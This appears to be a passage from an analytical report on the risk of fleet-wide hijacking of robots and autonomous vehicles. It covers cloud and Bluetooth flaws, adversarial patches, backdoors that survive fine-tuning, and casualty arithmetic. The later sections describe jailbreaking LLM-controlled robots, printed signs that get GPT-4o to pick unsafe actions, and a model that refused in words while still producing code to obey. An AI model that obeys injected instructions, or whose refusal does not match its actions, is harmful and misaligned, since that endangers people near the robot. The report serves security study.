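| DJI Romo vacuum | February 2026 | About 7,000 | Movement, cameras, microphones | Issued a fix, at first incomplete |
| Unitree G1 EDU humanoid | August 2026 | Any within Bluetooth range, until July | Full control of the software | Closed the main route in about two months |

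### One key for every robot

When an owner sets up a Unitree robot, a phone sends it the Wi-Fi details over Bluetooth. These messages are encrypted, but in 2025 every unit had the same keys. Security researcher Andreas Makris published the keys that July, so the encryption no longer protected the robots. The robots also didn't check the set-up messages for hidden commands, so anyone within Bluetooth range could take full control.

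IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) lists four affected models: the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. One flaw could affect both types because all Unitree models use firmware (built-in software) from the same codebase, according to *CVE-2025-35027* in the NVD, the US government's database of software flaws.

Makris and his colleague Kevin Finisterre alerted Unitree in May 2025, but it stopped answering them in July. They went public on 20 September. Nine days later, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. Some robots may have stayed exposed for much longer. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) describes a demonstration in May 2026 in which Benn Jordan ran his own commands on a Unitree dog through the Wi-Fi password.

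### Accounts that open other people's robots

DJI's servers checked that Azdoufal was a genuine customer but not which robot was his. *A simple attack method provided access to thousands of DJI Romo robovacs* attributes this to a server misconfiguration that made his login valid for all the robots. Tesla had made a similar mistake with its fleet server in 2017. DJI released a patch, according to the OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026), but TechRadar's *A simple hack gave the owner of a brand new DJI Romo* reports that the first patches did not fix every vulnerability.

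A four-digit PIN protected the camera and remote control on Ecovacs robots, but only the phone app checked it, not the robot or the server, so an intruder who bypassed the app's check didn't need the PIN. Ecovacs told one victim that someone had probably tried a password stolen from another website, but the PIN meant that a stolen password should not have been enough, according to an ABC News report in the AI Incident Database. Two researchers, Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke, had made the flaw public in December 2023. Ecovacs says it fixed the problem, but Giese called the fix insufficient, according to Android Authority.

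Giese had also found a way to control Ecovacs vacuums and lawnmowers over Bluetooth with only a smartphone. *Robot vacuum hacked .. photos, camera, audio*, a copy of another ABC report, puts the range at up to 140 metres. The reporter, who says he can't hack, took over a consenting owner's vacuum with Giese's help. According to PC Gamer, Ecovacs had told customers in August 2024 not to "worry excessively", saying such attacks needed specialised tools.

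The Unitree case of August 2026 involved a similar mistake. By then each G1 had its own key, which only Unitree's cloud could release. But the cloud gave the key to anyone with a free account, whether or not they owned the robot. Olivier Laflamme found this flaw and combined it with others in the robot's software to take full control of a nearby G1. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Unitree added an ownership check in July and paid Laflamme $5,000. Laflamme called the collaboration close to ideal, so Unitree seems to have improved how it handles security reports.

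The flaws in the robot itself take longer to fix. Unitree has prepared patches for most of them but has not said whether any public release includes the patches, according to Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026). The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) also found no confirmed patched version for owners to install.

### Permanent links to the maker

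A home or office router normally blocks outsiders from contacting the devices behind it. Connected robots get around this by opening a connection to the maker's servers and keeping it open, so commands can come back through it at any time.

Unitree's Go1 robot dog had a remote link that its owners didn't know about. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), a disclosure by a Texas hackers' group, describes it as an undocumented backdoor that gave Unitree, and anyone else with the right key, complete remote control. Makris and Finisterre recovered a key and counted 1,919 dogs that had connected to the service, according to CyberInsider. Some were at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon, ZME Science reports, and an intruder could have used them to get into the universities' networks.

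Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that anyone who found the web service could watch through the cameras of online robot dogs without a login. Controlling a dog also required its password, and the default worked unless the owner had changed it. But changing it could stop some of the dog's own programs from working, according to heise online's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover*. A researcher publicly warned about the service in December 2023, and Unitree took more than a year to withdraw the key.

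The G1 humanoid has permanent links too. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, recorded ten minutes of its traffic. Every five minutes the robot sent its servers a report on its battery, its joints and the programs it was running. The researchers could not confirm that it sent sound or video. Each report was about 4.6 kilobytes, but they measured about one megabit per second on the same connection, enough to carry 8,000 such reports in five minutes. The reports alone don't account for that rate, which may have been a brief peak.

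The researchers then ran an AI hacking agent on the robot itself. The agent mapped the robot's connections to Unitree's servers and prepared an attack on those servers, which the researchers did not carry out. Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, which built the agent and sells robot security, so he has an interest in showing that such tools matter. If such an attack worked, though, someone could buy one robot and use it to reach the servers that all the others connect to.

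Shipei Qu and two colleagues, however, used a flaw in Unitree's cloud services to take over any G1 connected to the internet, according to the abstract of their 2025 talk published by CCC, the German hackers' association.

Links like these also carry updates, which are a risk if the robot doesn't check their signatures. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) records a flaw in how Unitree packs and unpacks its firmware. The flaw seemed to affect every model Unitree sold in February 2026, but nobody had published a way to install malicious firmware without the owner's knowledge. Makris warns that an intruder who gets in another way could also stop a robot from installing new firmware, including security fixes.

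### How robot-to-robot spread works

An attacker who breaches a central server can reach every robot that is online, wherever it is. A hijack can also spread from robot to robot, with each hijacked robot attacking others nearby. This is slower and more local, but it can reach robots that have no internet connection, and the maker can't stop it by switching off a server.

In 2025, robot-to-robot infection was only an inference. Makris and Finisterre said an infected robot could find and infect others over Bluetooth, but their published proof of concept only rebooted a robot. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* replied that real spread would depend on how owners set up, patch and run their robots. In 2026, Laflamme demonstrated the spread on a small scale, when one hijacked G1 attacked another in the same room. He reproduced the flaws on four robots but tested the spread on only two, so nobody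 has shown an infection passing from robot to robot through a whole building.

The robots also need the same flaw. Laflamme's method works on one hardware version of the G1 EDU with firmware 1.4.5 to 1.5.2, so a robot dog or an updated humanoid in the middle of a chain might stop the attack from spreading further.

A simple model shows how close together the robots would have to be. If robots stand at random places on a flat surface, the average number of vulnerable robots within range of each one is:

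k = s × D × πr²

Here D is the number of robots per unit of area, s is the share with the flaw and r is the range. Mathematicians who study random networks have found that a chain can keep growing across the whole area only if k is above about 4.5. Below that, it stops after reaching a small cluster of robots.

If the range is 30 metres, an outbreak would need about 1,600 vulnerable robots per square kilometre, or roughly 190,000 in a city the size of San Francisco. No city has nearly that many humanoids. But a warehouse or laboratory with dozens of identical robots in one hall is well above the threshold, and one infected robot could probably reach them all. The threshold is lower if robots move around, because each comes within range of more of the others, and higher if walls shorten the range.

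Range matters a great deal because the calculation squares it. If one vacuum could attack another from 140 metres, the range reported for the Ecovacs flaw, about 9,000 vulnerable vacuums in San Francisco would be enough, and vacuums would probably be the likelier carriers. But that range is for a smartphone attacking a vacuum, and nobody has shown that a vacuum can attack another vacuum.

Robot-to-robot spread can also depend on a server. Laflamme's method needed each new robot's key from Unitree's cloud, so the ownership check that Unitree added in July should have stopped the spread to other people's robots. The method could still work for an attacker who already had the keys, or who stole the account of a laboratory that had registered all its robots together.

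### Was it really less work?

The research team that took over a Nissan Leaf needed more than a year. Laflamme spent about three months on the G1. He and a colleague spent seven days together on an earlier attack on Unitree's Go2 robot dog (Laflamme, 2026, *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*). Azdoufal only wanted to play with his vacuum and had not set out to attack anything.

The comparison is rough because the teams differed in size and skill. Researchers also choose their targets partly by price, and Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that they focus on Unitree because its robots are affordable and easy to get. The evidence therefore comes mostly from cheap robots, many made by one company. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of robot dogs, finds stark differences in security between makers.

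Unitree's robots may not be among the least secure. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues call the G1's security the most mature they have seen in a commercial robot. But they also count its lack of built-in secrets as a strength, which contradicts their own finding that all units shared keys.

### What could a hijacked robot do?

A car is far more dangerous than a robot in a collision because it is usually heavier and faster, and kinetic energy is half the mass times the square of the speed. The masses and speeds below are round figures for illustration.

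| Machine | Mass | Speed | Energy | Usual way to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | 4 kg | 0.3 m/s | 0.2 joules | Pick it up |
| Robot dog | 15 kg | 3 m/s | 70 joules | Handheld controller |
| Humanoid | 40 kg | 2 m/s | 80 joules | Handheld controller or power switch |
| Loaded warehouse robot | 700 kg | 1.5 m/s | 800 joules | Emergency-stop button |
| Car in a city | 2,000 kg | 13 m/s | 170,000 joules | Brakes |

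A hijacked robot vacuum can do little physical harm beyond tripping someone on the stairs. It mainly threatens privacy, since it has a camera and a map of the home, and many people own one.

Warehouse robots are heavy enough to crush a person, but they often work in areas that people rarely enter. A hacker would be more likely to halt the warehouse than to hurt someone, since robots that share one control system could all stop or block each other's routes. Delivery robots in hospitals work much closer to people. Aethon's hospital robots, for example, carry medicines and linen. In 2022 the security company Cynerio found flaws in their server that would have let a hacker drive the robots, and Aethon fixed them.

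The danger from a hijacked robot dog depends on where it works and what it carries. Makris worries about police in Nottinghamshire, England, who had begun testing a Go2. An intruder could use a police robot to watch an operation or walk it into the officers' path.

A humanoid has arms and often hands, so in principle it could open doors, move objects and pick up tools. An intruder would still have to get it to do these things, and today's humanoids are clumsy even when their owners control them. The dangers Laflamme lists include spying, replacing the robot's AI models and switching off its collision detection. He warns that a G1, which weighs about 90 pounds, could run into a child and seriously injure them.

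Stopping a hijacked humanoid safely is also hard. If its emergency stop relies on the robot's software to carry out a wireless command, an intruder who controls that software can disable the stop. A switch that cuts the power always works, but a humanoid without power falls over, whereas a wheeled robot stops. A 40-kilogram humanoid falling from standing height releases about 240 joules, three times its kinetic energy when walking.

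### Weaker rules than for cars

The European Union requires security approval for new car models but has no equivalent for robots. Its Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most connected products, including robots, to build in protection and supply security updates, but most of its duties begin only in December 2027. Since September 2026, makers have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting.

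Repairs to robots are also harder for the public to track than repairs to cars. G1 owners don't yet know which firmware contains the repair, whereas Fiat Chrysler had to publish its progress after the Jeep hack. Until a repair is available, G1 owners have few good options. In 2025 Mayoral-Vilches advised Unitree owners to keep their robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and disable Bluetooth, but added that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real".

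### Are robots too few, slow or fenced off to matter?

The usual reply is that most types of robot are still few in number, slow or kept away from people. The point about speed is correct. A humanoid at walking pace has about 1/2,000 of the kinetic energy of a car in a city, so hijacking thousands of humanoids would probably kill far fewer people than hijacking thousands of cars. But speed matters less when a robot holds a knife, stands next to a stove or hands out medicine.

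Many factory robots work behind fences, which protect people even if an intruder takes control of the robot. Robot vacuums in homes have no such barrier, and makers of humanoid robots hope to sell them for work alongside people. A safety rule that exists only in software, such as slowing down when someone comes near, is less reliable than a fence because an intruder may be able to switch it off.

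The number of robots in use varies by type. Makers sell robot vacuums by the million, and Amazon said in 2025 that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot. Humanoids are much rarer, with the largest makers shipping thousands a year. The number of robots that share software matters more than the total, and the market for robot dogs is concentrated, with only two main makers according to Knuhtsen, Patel and Ciminelli (2025).

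If a maker ships 5,000 humanoids this year and doubles its shipments each year, it will have shipped 155,000 within five years. Even if they were all in San Francisco and had the same flaw, there would be fewer than the 190,000 needed for an infection to spread across the city by Bluetooth. But an intruder on the maker's server could reach every robot that was online, in any city.

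## Can one attack on the driving or robot model work on every copy?

Hijacking robots through their maker's server requires a network flaw, but an attacker can also target the model that turns camera images into movements. This takes no break-in, only something placed in front of the camera that the model misreads. Whatever fools one machine is likely to fool the rest of the fleet in similar conditions.

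### Why copies fail together

A trained model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an image into a decision. Two copies with the same weights give the same output for the same image, apart from models that choose their output partly at random. Real cameras never record exactly the same image twice, because the distance, angle and light vary, so an attacker wants an object that works from many views. If x is an image, δ is the altered object and L measures how wrong the model's output is, the attacker looks for the δ that maximises:

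average over many x of L(model output for x with δ in view)

An object that scores high on this measure for one car will probably score high for the whole fleet, because another car's view is just one more x.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested whether printed-style signs meant to make a simulated drone land on the wrong roof would also work on images they weren't tuned to. Signs tuned to a single image misled the drone's model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, in 84% of tests on that image but 48% on new images. Signs tuned to many images worked in 73% of tests on those images and 71% on new ones.

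Identical copies also let an attacker practise in private. Anyone who buys a car or a humanoid robot has the same AI model as every other owner on that software release, and can test objects on it until one makes it fail. Robotaxis are harder to practise on because the operator keeps all the cars.

### Patches that disrupt a robot arm

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs movements. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) designed a square pattern that covers about 5% of the camera image and stops such models from working properly. They made it using OpenVLA, which anyone can download, and then tested it on other models in a simulator, where a robot arm picked up and moved objects. Each result on these other models comes from 400 attempts.

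| Model under attack | Relation to the model used to make the patch | Tasks completed without the patch | Tasks completed with the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Same model | 76.5% | 0.5% |
| OpenVLA-oft, one version for all tasks | Same base, further training | 98.25% | 5.75% |
| OpenVLA-oft, four specialised versions | Same base, further training | 97% | 43.5% |
| π0 | Different base | 92% | 86% |

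A patch of random noise reduced OpenVLA's success rate only from 76.5% to 71.7%, so the attack patch did not work mainly by covering part of the image. The attack patch also worked on models that developers had trained further from the same base model, but it had little effect on π0, which has a different design and training data.

The attack probably works better in the simulator than on real robots. When the researchers made the patch with a version of OpenVLA trained on footage of real robots, the first OpenVLA-oft model still completed 40% of its tasks. They also tried a patch on a real arm, which failed all three attempts at each of three tasks, but nine attempts are too few to give a reliable rate. They say that real scenes are more cluttered and blurred, and that a real arm smooths out its movements, which can absorb a brief mistake.

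The patch made the arm fail at its task but did not make it perform a movement the attacker chose. This is closer to sabotage than to hijacking, though a failed movement could still hurt someone if the robot was holding something hot or sharp.

### Weaker effects on commercial cars

Researchers have studied altered road signs for longer than patches meant to fool robots. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition and reported that it worked consistently in real driving. Later tests on several car models suggest that such attacks usually fail.

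Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, reproduced three published attacks that use stickers to hide a stop sign or a speed limit sign from a car's camera. They tested the attacks on four recent car models from leading brands in the United States. In 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and sticker design, the stickers had no effect in any of three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original researchers tried their attacks on unfamiliar laboratory models.

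The other two combinations worked in all three runs, both against stop signs on the same car model. Most models would see a given sign, but every car of the vulnerable model would probably miss it in the same conditions. The low average, about one in 15, therefore understates the risk to that model. An attacker who wanted to affect it would need only one of the designs that worked.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs is a major reason why the attacks failed. Three of the four models remembered a sign for at least a minute after seeing it for one second, and forgot it only after driving past. To hide a sign from such a car, the sticker has to work at every moment when the car could detect it. A fake sign only has to fool the car once. If a car has n separate chances to detect a sign, and the attack works on each with probability q, then:

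P(hiding a real sign) = qⁿ

P(making a fake sign appear) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a car has ten images in which to detect a sign, a sticker that works on 90% of images hides the sign throughout only 35% of passes. A fake sign that works on just 10% of images fools the car at least once in 65% of passes. In practice, the gap would be smaller because consecutive images look alike, so the results are not independent. When the researchers took the car's memory into account, the success rates of some published hiding attacks fell from 50% to 90% down to 6.6% or less.

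But memory can't explain all the results on real cars. No sticker worked on the one car model without it, yet the model that missed the stop signs had it. Other differences in the cars' software, which makers don't publish, must matter too.

The tests took place at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in sunny weather, and measured whether the sign appeared on the driver's display, not whether the car braked. The researchers did not try fake signs on the four cars, although their analysis suggests that fake signs would work better. A fake stop sign could make a car brake unexpectedly in traffic.

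### Triggers hidden in a model

A backdoor is behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when the model encounters a particular trigger. Without the trigger, the robot works normally, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

Robot developers often take a base model that someone else has published and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of their own tasks. Fine-tuning used to offer some protection because it tended to erase backdoors, but *Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) showed that a backdoor can survive it. Fine-tuning mainly changes the parts of a model that produce movements. The parts that process images and language change 100 to 1,000 times less, so a backdoor there mostly stays in place.

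In their experiments, the trigger was an everyday object, such as a blue mug on the table. They measured success by comparing the altered model with a normal one:

attack success = (1 − A/B) × (C/D)

A and B are the shares of tasks that the altered and normal models complete when the trigger is present, and C and D are the corresponding shares when it is absent. The score is high only if the altered model fails with the mug in view and works normally without it.

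After fine-tuning on clean examples, the backdoor's average score in simulation was 95.3% on OpenVLA and 85.9% on π0.5, a successor to π0. An earlier type of backdoor scored 31.7% and 45.2%. Adding noise to the images or compressing them heavily did little to weaken the attack, perhaps because a mug is still recognisable in a poor picture. Resetting a fifth of OpenVLA's components only reduced the score to 90.4%.

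On a real robot arm the score was 79.8%, but that figure makes the effect sound larger than it was, because even the normal model completed only 29% of its tasks on this arm. The altered model completed 28% without the trigger mug and about 5% with it.

The researchers also assumed that the attacker had full control of the base model before its release, as a dishonest publisher or an intruder on the publisher's servers might. An attacker who could only slip a few bad examples into the training data would have a harder task, and the experiments don't show whether such an attack would work.

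A backdoor with a rare trigger will probably pass a staged rollout, but few machines in the fleet will encounter the trigger on a given day. A common trigger would affect many machines at once, but engineers would be more likely to notice the backdoor in testing. An attacker could avoid this trade-off by choosing a trigger that is rare during testing but that the attacker can make common later.

### Hostile text and speech

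Models that follow verbal instructions can also follow them from the wrong person. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues got three systems controlled by language models to accept harmful instructions the systems would normally refuse, often with a 100% success rate. One was Unitree's Go2 robot dog, which the researchers could interact with only by voice.

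*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, says that such methods require a lot of computing and significant access to the model. The access requirement doesn't fit the robot dog well, since talking to it was enough. The survey also describes cases in which a model refuses a command in words but still produces the code to carry it out, so a refusal doesn't prove that the robot won't obey.

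If a robot can read, an attacker can mislead it with a printed sign instead of talking to it. Burbano and colleagues put a small robot car in front of an obstacle and asked a model whether to stop or proceed. With no sign in view, GPT-4o wrongly answered "proceed" in 4% of tests. With a sign telling it to go on, it did so in 88% of tests when the sign was on the obstacle and 93% when the sign was to one side. InternVL, a smaller open model, gave the wrong answer in 17% of tests with no sign, 54% with the sign on the obstacle and 42% with it to one side. In one case, GPT-4o wrote that the car might collide with something, but then treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

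The researchers scored the models' answers to photographs from the car's camera, so these rates measure bad decisions, not crashes. They also tested signs in photographs of real streets. GPT-4o gave the driving command the attacker wanted in 82% of tests on images they had not used to design the signs, compared with 2% without a sign. In a simulator that ran the whole landing, the drone always chose the safe roof when there was no sign, but chose the hazardous one in 92% of runs with a sign.

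These signs gave the attacker more control than the patches did, because the model carried out a command the attacker chose. But the models were general-purpose, not any robotaxi's software, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Newer models may be better at judging which instructions to ignore, but they may also be better at reading, which Burbano and colleagues think made GPT-4o easier to mislead than InternVL.

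A car that ignored all text would be safe from such signs, but it would also miss real ones, such as the ramp closure signs that Waymo's cars have driven past. Burbano and colleagues conclude that a model has to determine whether an instruction fits the situation, which is much harder than filtering out text.

*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes hostile text in a robot's surroundings from hostile text in the task it receives, for example through a compromised task queue. The paper calls its success rates an upper bound because the researchers gave the text directly to the model, whereas real cameras sometimes misread words. The task queue is the greater worry for a fleet because one altered task could reach every robot that takes work from the same queue, while a sign affects only the robots that can see it. Altering a task requires access to a server, so the network protections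 described earlier would help.

### Why the attacker has to be there

The strongest limit on attacks with objects and signs is probably that they only affect cars that pass them. Suppose a robotaxi passes a given intersection every ten minutes, so that six pass a hostile sign there each hour. To reach 4,000 different cars in an hour, an attacker would need signs at nearly 700 such intersections. After the first incidents, the operator could also tell its cars to avoid the area, as Waymo did with flooded roads. Such an attack would therefore probably cause several cars to make the same mistake in one place rather than make the whole fleet fail.

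A spoken command can get around this limit if many machines hear the same broadcast. In 2017 a Burger King television advert activated Google smart speakers in viewers' homes before Google blocked it later that day. Unlike those speakers, home robots can move, and any that obey every voice could have the same weakness.

Combining several types of sensor helps against some attacks. A sticker that hides an obstacle from a camera doesn't change the distance that lidar measures. But lidar is little help in reading a sign, so a car has to rely on its cameras or on a map that already shows the sign. Maps are least useful for temporary signs at roadworks, which are also easy for an attacker to imitate.

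A rule-based safety check can override the model. A sensor that stopped the small robot car whenever something was close ahead would have kept it from hitting the obstacle, regardless of the sign. Such rules work well for preventing collisions because distance is easy to measure. They are less useful when the attacker wants something that looks physically safe, such as a wrong turn or a needless stop.

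### One base model, many makers

If several companies build robots on the same open base model, a flaw in that model could affect all their products, even if the companies share no servers and install different updates. Reliability engineers would call this a common-cause failure.

Laboratory work partly supports this. The patch designed on OpenVLA also disrupted models fine-tuned from OpenVLA, and the hidden triggers survived fine-tuning in all three model families that Zhou and colleagues tested. But both studies used research models, and neither tested robots from different makers. Companies also rarely say which base model they started from, so it is unclear how many products could share such a flaw.

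Earlier research on algorithmic monoculture found that a shared base model does not always make models fail on the same cases. This finding is less reassuring about attacks than about accidents, because an attacker can search for the weaknesses the models do share.

A flaw in a base model would also be hard to repair. The model's publisher could release a fixed version but could not install it on other companies' robots. Each robot maker would have to find out that it was affected, fine-tune the new version, test it and send it to its robots, and some makers might no longer exist.

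Using different base models seems to help, since the patch barely affected π0. It would not stop an attacker who could download both models and design a separate patch for each.

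## How many people could a fleet-wide failure or hijacking harm?

The number of people hurt depends mostly on what the vehicles do when they fail. There are four main scenarios:

- Many vehicles stop at once and block a city, which delays ambulances and fire engines.
- An intruder drives cars or robots into people.
- An intruder makes electric vehicles charge together and destabilises the power grid.
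- A region loses a form of transport it has come to depend on.

A software fault could block a city's streets or leave it without transport, as has happened on a small scale in San Francisco and Wuhan. Deliberately driving vehicles into people would require an attacker, and in practice so would making them all charge at once. No fleet-wide failure of road vehicles is known to have killed anyone, so estimates of the harm have to come from simulations and arithmetic.

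### Blocking a city

Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, calculated how many cars an attacker would have to disable to stop traffic in Manhattan. They started with a single road. Disabled cars block it if they line up across every lane so closely that no other car can weave between them. The researchers count two disabled cars in neighbouring lanes as a barrier if their centres are less than 14 metres apart, which is twice the space a car takes up in dense traffic. If the cars stop at random places, the probability of a complete blockage is:

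P = 1 − (1 − bᵏ⁻¹)^(nᵏ), where b = (s/L)(2 − s/L)

Here k is the number of lanes, n is the number of disabled cars in each lane, L is the length of the road and s is the 14 metres. The term b is the chance that any two disabled cars in neighbouring lanes form a barrier. For a road one kilometre long, the formula gives these results:

| Lanes | Chance of blockage with 6 disabled cars per lane | With 13 per lane |
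|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 99% |
| 3 | 15% | 82% |
| 4 | 3% | 46% |

Six cars per lane is less than 5% of the cars in bumper-to-bumper traffic. The formula closely matched the team's traffic simulations. It also held when they randomly disabled some of the cars in recordings of real drivers' movements.

The researchers then marked each street on a map of Manhattan as open or blocked, according to its probability of being blocked, and checked which intersections drivers could still reach from one another. The method comes from percolation theory, the branch of physics that studies when scattered pieces join up across a whole system. Below about 10 disabled cars per kilometre of lane, only small areas were cut off. At about 13, the network broke into separate parts of similar size, and above 20 nearly every road was blocked.

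Thirteen cars per kilometre of lane is about 10% of what Manhattan's streets can hold, or 30% of the cars on them in moderate traffic. Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019), the university's announcement of the study, says that stalling 20% of cars at rush hour would freeze traffic completely, and that stalling 10% would stop emergency vehicles from getting through quickly. Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each made about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. The researchers estimate that disabling one of these makes at rush hour would have a more than 40% chance of disrupting the whole city, and that disabling two would have a more than 95% chance.

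A robotaxi company has far fewer cars. Manhattan has roughly 800 km of streets, so if they average two or three lanes, the threshold is about 20,000 to 30,000 disabled cars. That is at least four times Waymo's whole fleet. According to Potter, that fleet serves 15 metropolitan areas. A smaller number of disabled cars could still paralyse a neighbourhood. With 2,500, over 95% of Manhattan's streets generally stayed open, but in one run the cars blocked more than 70% of the roads in the area just south of Central Park.

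The model treats each road as either open or blocked. It leaves out the queues that build up behind a blockage and spill into other streets, panic, and any attempt to stop cars where they would do the most harm. Peter Yunker, who co-led the study, thinks cities without Manhattan's regular grid could fare worse because drivers there have fewer alternative routes. On the other hand, the model also leaves out tow trucks and people pushing disabled cars aside or driving along the pavement. It counts every single-lane street as blocked once any cars are disabled, even if none of them is on that street. The researchers say they are not estimating how likely such an attack is.

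*Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (Vivek, 2020) also accounts for how queues spread from blocked roads. In its simulations, a single blocked road eventually jammed an entire small grid. The paper then applies the method to Boston, using phone records of morning rush-hour trips. About 10% of the fastest routes passed through one intersection, and almost 80% passed through the busiest 5% of intersections. The paper calculates that if an attacker blocked some of these, stopped vehicles would fill half the city's road space in two to four hours. This is probably too pessimistic, because the calculation assumes that drivers keep entering at the rush-hour rate throughout and cannot change their route. Most people would turn round or stay at home once they heard the news.

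The Boston result matters for robotaxis because their operator chooses where they go. If ten stopped cars were enough to close an intersection, 800 robotaxis could close 80. An intruder who controlled dispatch could therefore do much more damage than if the same cars stopped at random.

Even blocking a city completely would probably not cause mass deaths by itself. Manhattan, with about 1.6 million residents, would have four or five cardiac arrests outside hospital a day at the usual US rate of about one per 1,000 people a year. About one in ten of those patients would normally survive, so if no ambulance got through for a day, there would be about half an extra death from cardiac arrest. Even if all other emergencies made the toll 20 times as high, there would be around ten extra deaths.

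The toll could be much higher if the blockage coincided with a large fire, an earthquake or an attack. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reviews cases where stopping made things worse. In one, a driverless vehicle blocked emergency vehicles on their way to a mass shooting. In another, a service robot hesitated while crossing a road and held up a fire crew.

### Driving cars into people

The best-known estimate of deaths from a mass hijacking comes from *Kill Switch*, a 2019 report by Consumer Watchdog, a US campaign group that worked with anonymous car industry engineers. In its scenario, an attacker infects cars over weeks or months with software that disables their brakes and airbags at a set time. The report estimates about 3,000 deaths, roughly the toll of the attacks of 11 September 2001.

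| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with the flaw | One model year from a large maker | 3,000,000 |
| Infected before the attack | 80% | 2,400,000 |
| On the road at that moment | 7% | 168,000 |
| Crash | 80% | 134,400 |
| Deaths | One per 200 crashes | 672 |

These assumptions give 672 deaths, or about one for every 4,500 cars with the flaw. Consumer Watchdog then argues that the rate could rise to one per 1,000 cars, because the airbags would be off, the attacker would be trying to kill and ambulances would be overwhelmed. Each reason is plausible, but the report does not calculate their effect, so more than three-quarters of the estimated 3,000 deaths are based on judgement.

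Three million cars is a high figure for a single model year. Based on the report's market shares, only General Motors sold nearly that many in the United States, while Toyota and Ford sold about 2.5 million each. But a flaw can affect several model years, as the Jeep flaw did, and Consumer Watchdog says the toll could then be several times higher.

The 80% infection rate has no source. To reach it, the attacker would have to infect 2.4 million cars without any owner, dealer or mobile operator noticing. A malicious update sent through the maker's servers could perhaps infect that many quickly. A worm that spread from car to car would take longer and create unusual network traffic, so someone would be more likely to spot it.

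Consumer Watchdog's estimate of the share of cars on the road seems reasonable. It uses a national peak of about 19 million vehicles and picks 4 PM Pacific time to catch the evening rush hour across the country. It is then 7 PM on the East Coast, where the rush is mostly over, but people drive new cars more than old ones, which would push the share up.

The crash rate is the weakest assumption. A driver who loses the brakes in slow traffic may hit the car in front at walking pace or manage to stop with the parking brake. The attack on the Jeep's brakes also worked mainly at low speed. If only 20% of the cars crashed, the calculation would give 168 deaths instead of 672.

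One death per 200 crashes is close to the US average for crashes reported to the police. That rate could be too low for this attack, because the brakes and airbags worked in most of those crashes, or too high for rush hour, when many cars are moving slowly.

### A simple calculation anyone can change

Much of the uncertainty fits into a shorter formula:

deaths = vehicles controlled × share moving × chance that a hijacked vehicle kills someone

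If an intruder controlled 4,000 robotaxis, half of them were moving and each moving car had a 1% chance of killing someone, the expected toll would be 20 deaths. For a million private cars with a tenth of them moving, it would be 1,000. The 1% is an assumption, since nobody has data on hijacked fleets. The result rises or falls in proportion to it:

| Chance that a moving hijacked vehicle kills someone | 4,000 robotaxis, half moving | 1,000,000 private cars, a tenth moving |
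|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 100 |
| 0.4% | 8 | 400 |
| 1% | 20 | 1,000 |
| 1.8% | 36 | 1,800 |
| 10% | 200 | 10,000 |

The 0.4% and 1.8% rows correspond to Consumer Watchdog's estimate before and after it raised the death rate. An attacker who only disabled the brakes might cause a death rate near 0.4%. An attacker who could steer the cars towards pedestrians might cause one above 10%, though the cars' collision avoidance would also have to be off.

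The formula gives an upper limit only if each input is an upper limit. A single vehicle can kill many people, as in Nice in 2016, when a man drove a truck into a crowd and killed 86. An attacker who steered a few hijacked vehicles into crowds might therefore cause more deaths than one who made thousands crash at random.

Humanoid robots add little to the total for now. If an intruder controlled 5,000 of them, half were switched on, and each of those had a 0.1% chance of killing someone, the expected toll would be two or three deaths. The assumed chance is lower than for a car because a walking humanoid has much less kinetic energy.

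### What an attacker would need at the same time

To cause deaths on this scale, an attacker would need to gain remote access to the vehicles, control how they move and coordinate them, all before the operator cut the connection.

| Requirement | Has anyone demonstrated it? |
|---|---|
| Reach: a way to send commands to a large share of the fleet | Yes, for millions of cars |
| Safety-critical control: steering, braking or propulsion | Yes, but only on a few test cars |
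| Timing: many vehicles acting together while they are moving | No, though more than 100 cars stopped together by accident in Wuhan |
| Delay: enough time before the operator cuts the link | Not in an attack, though Rivian took up to 90 minutes to halt a faulty update |

Nobody has demonstrated all four together. The closest case is from 2017, when Jason Hughes gained access to Tesla's fleet server, which gave him both reach and a command that could move a car a short distance.

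One break-in can meet several of the four requirements, so multiplying their small probabilities would give a wrong estimate of the chance of an attack. Control of a maker's update channel, for example, would provide both reach and safety-critical control. Malicious software could also start the attack at a set time, so cutting the link once the attack began would not help.

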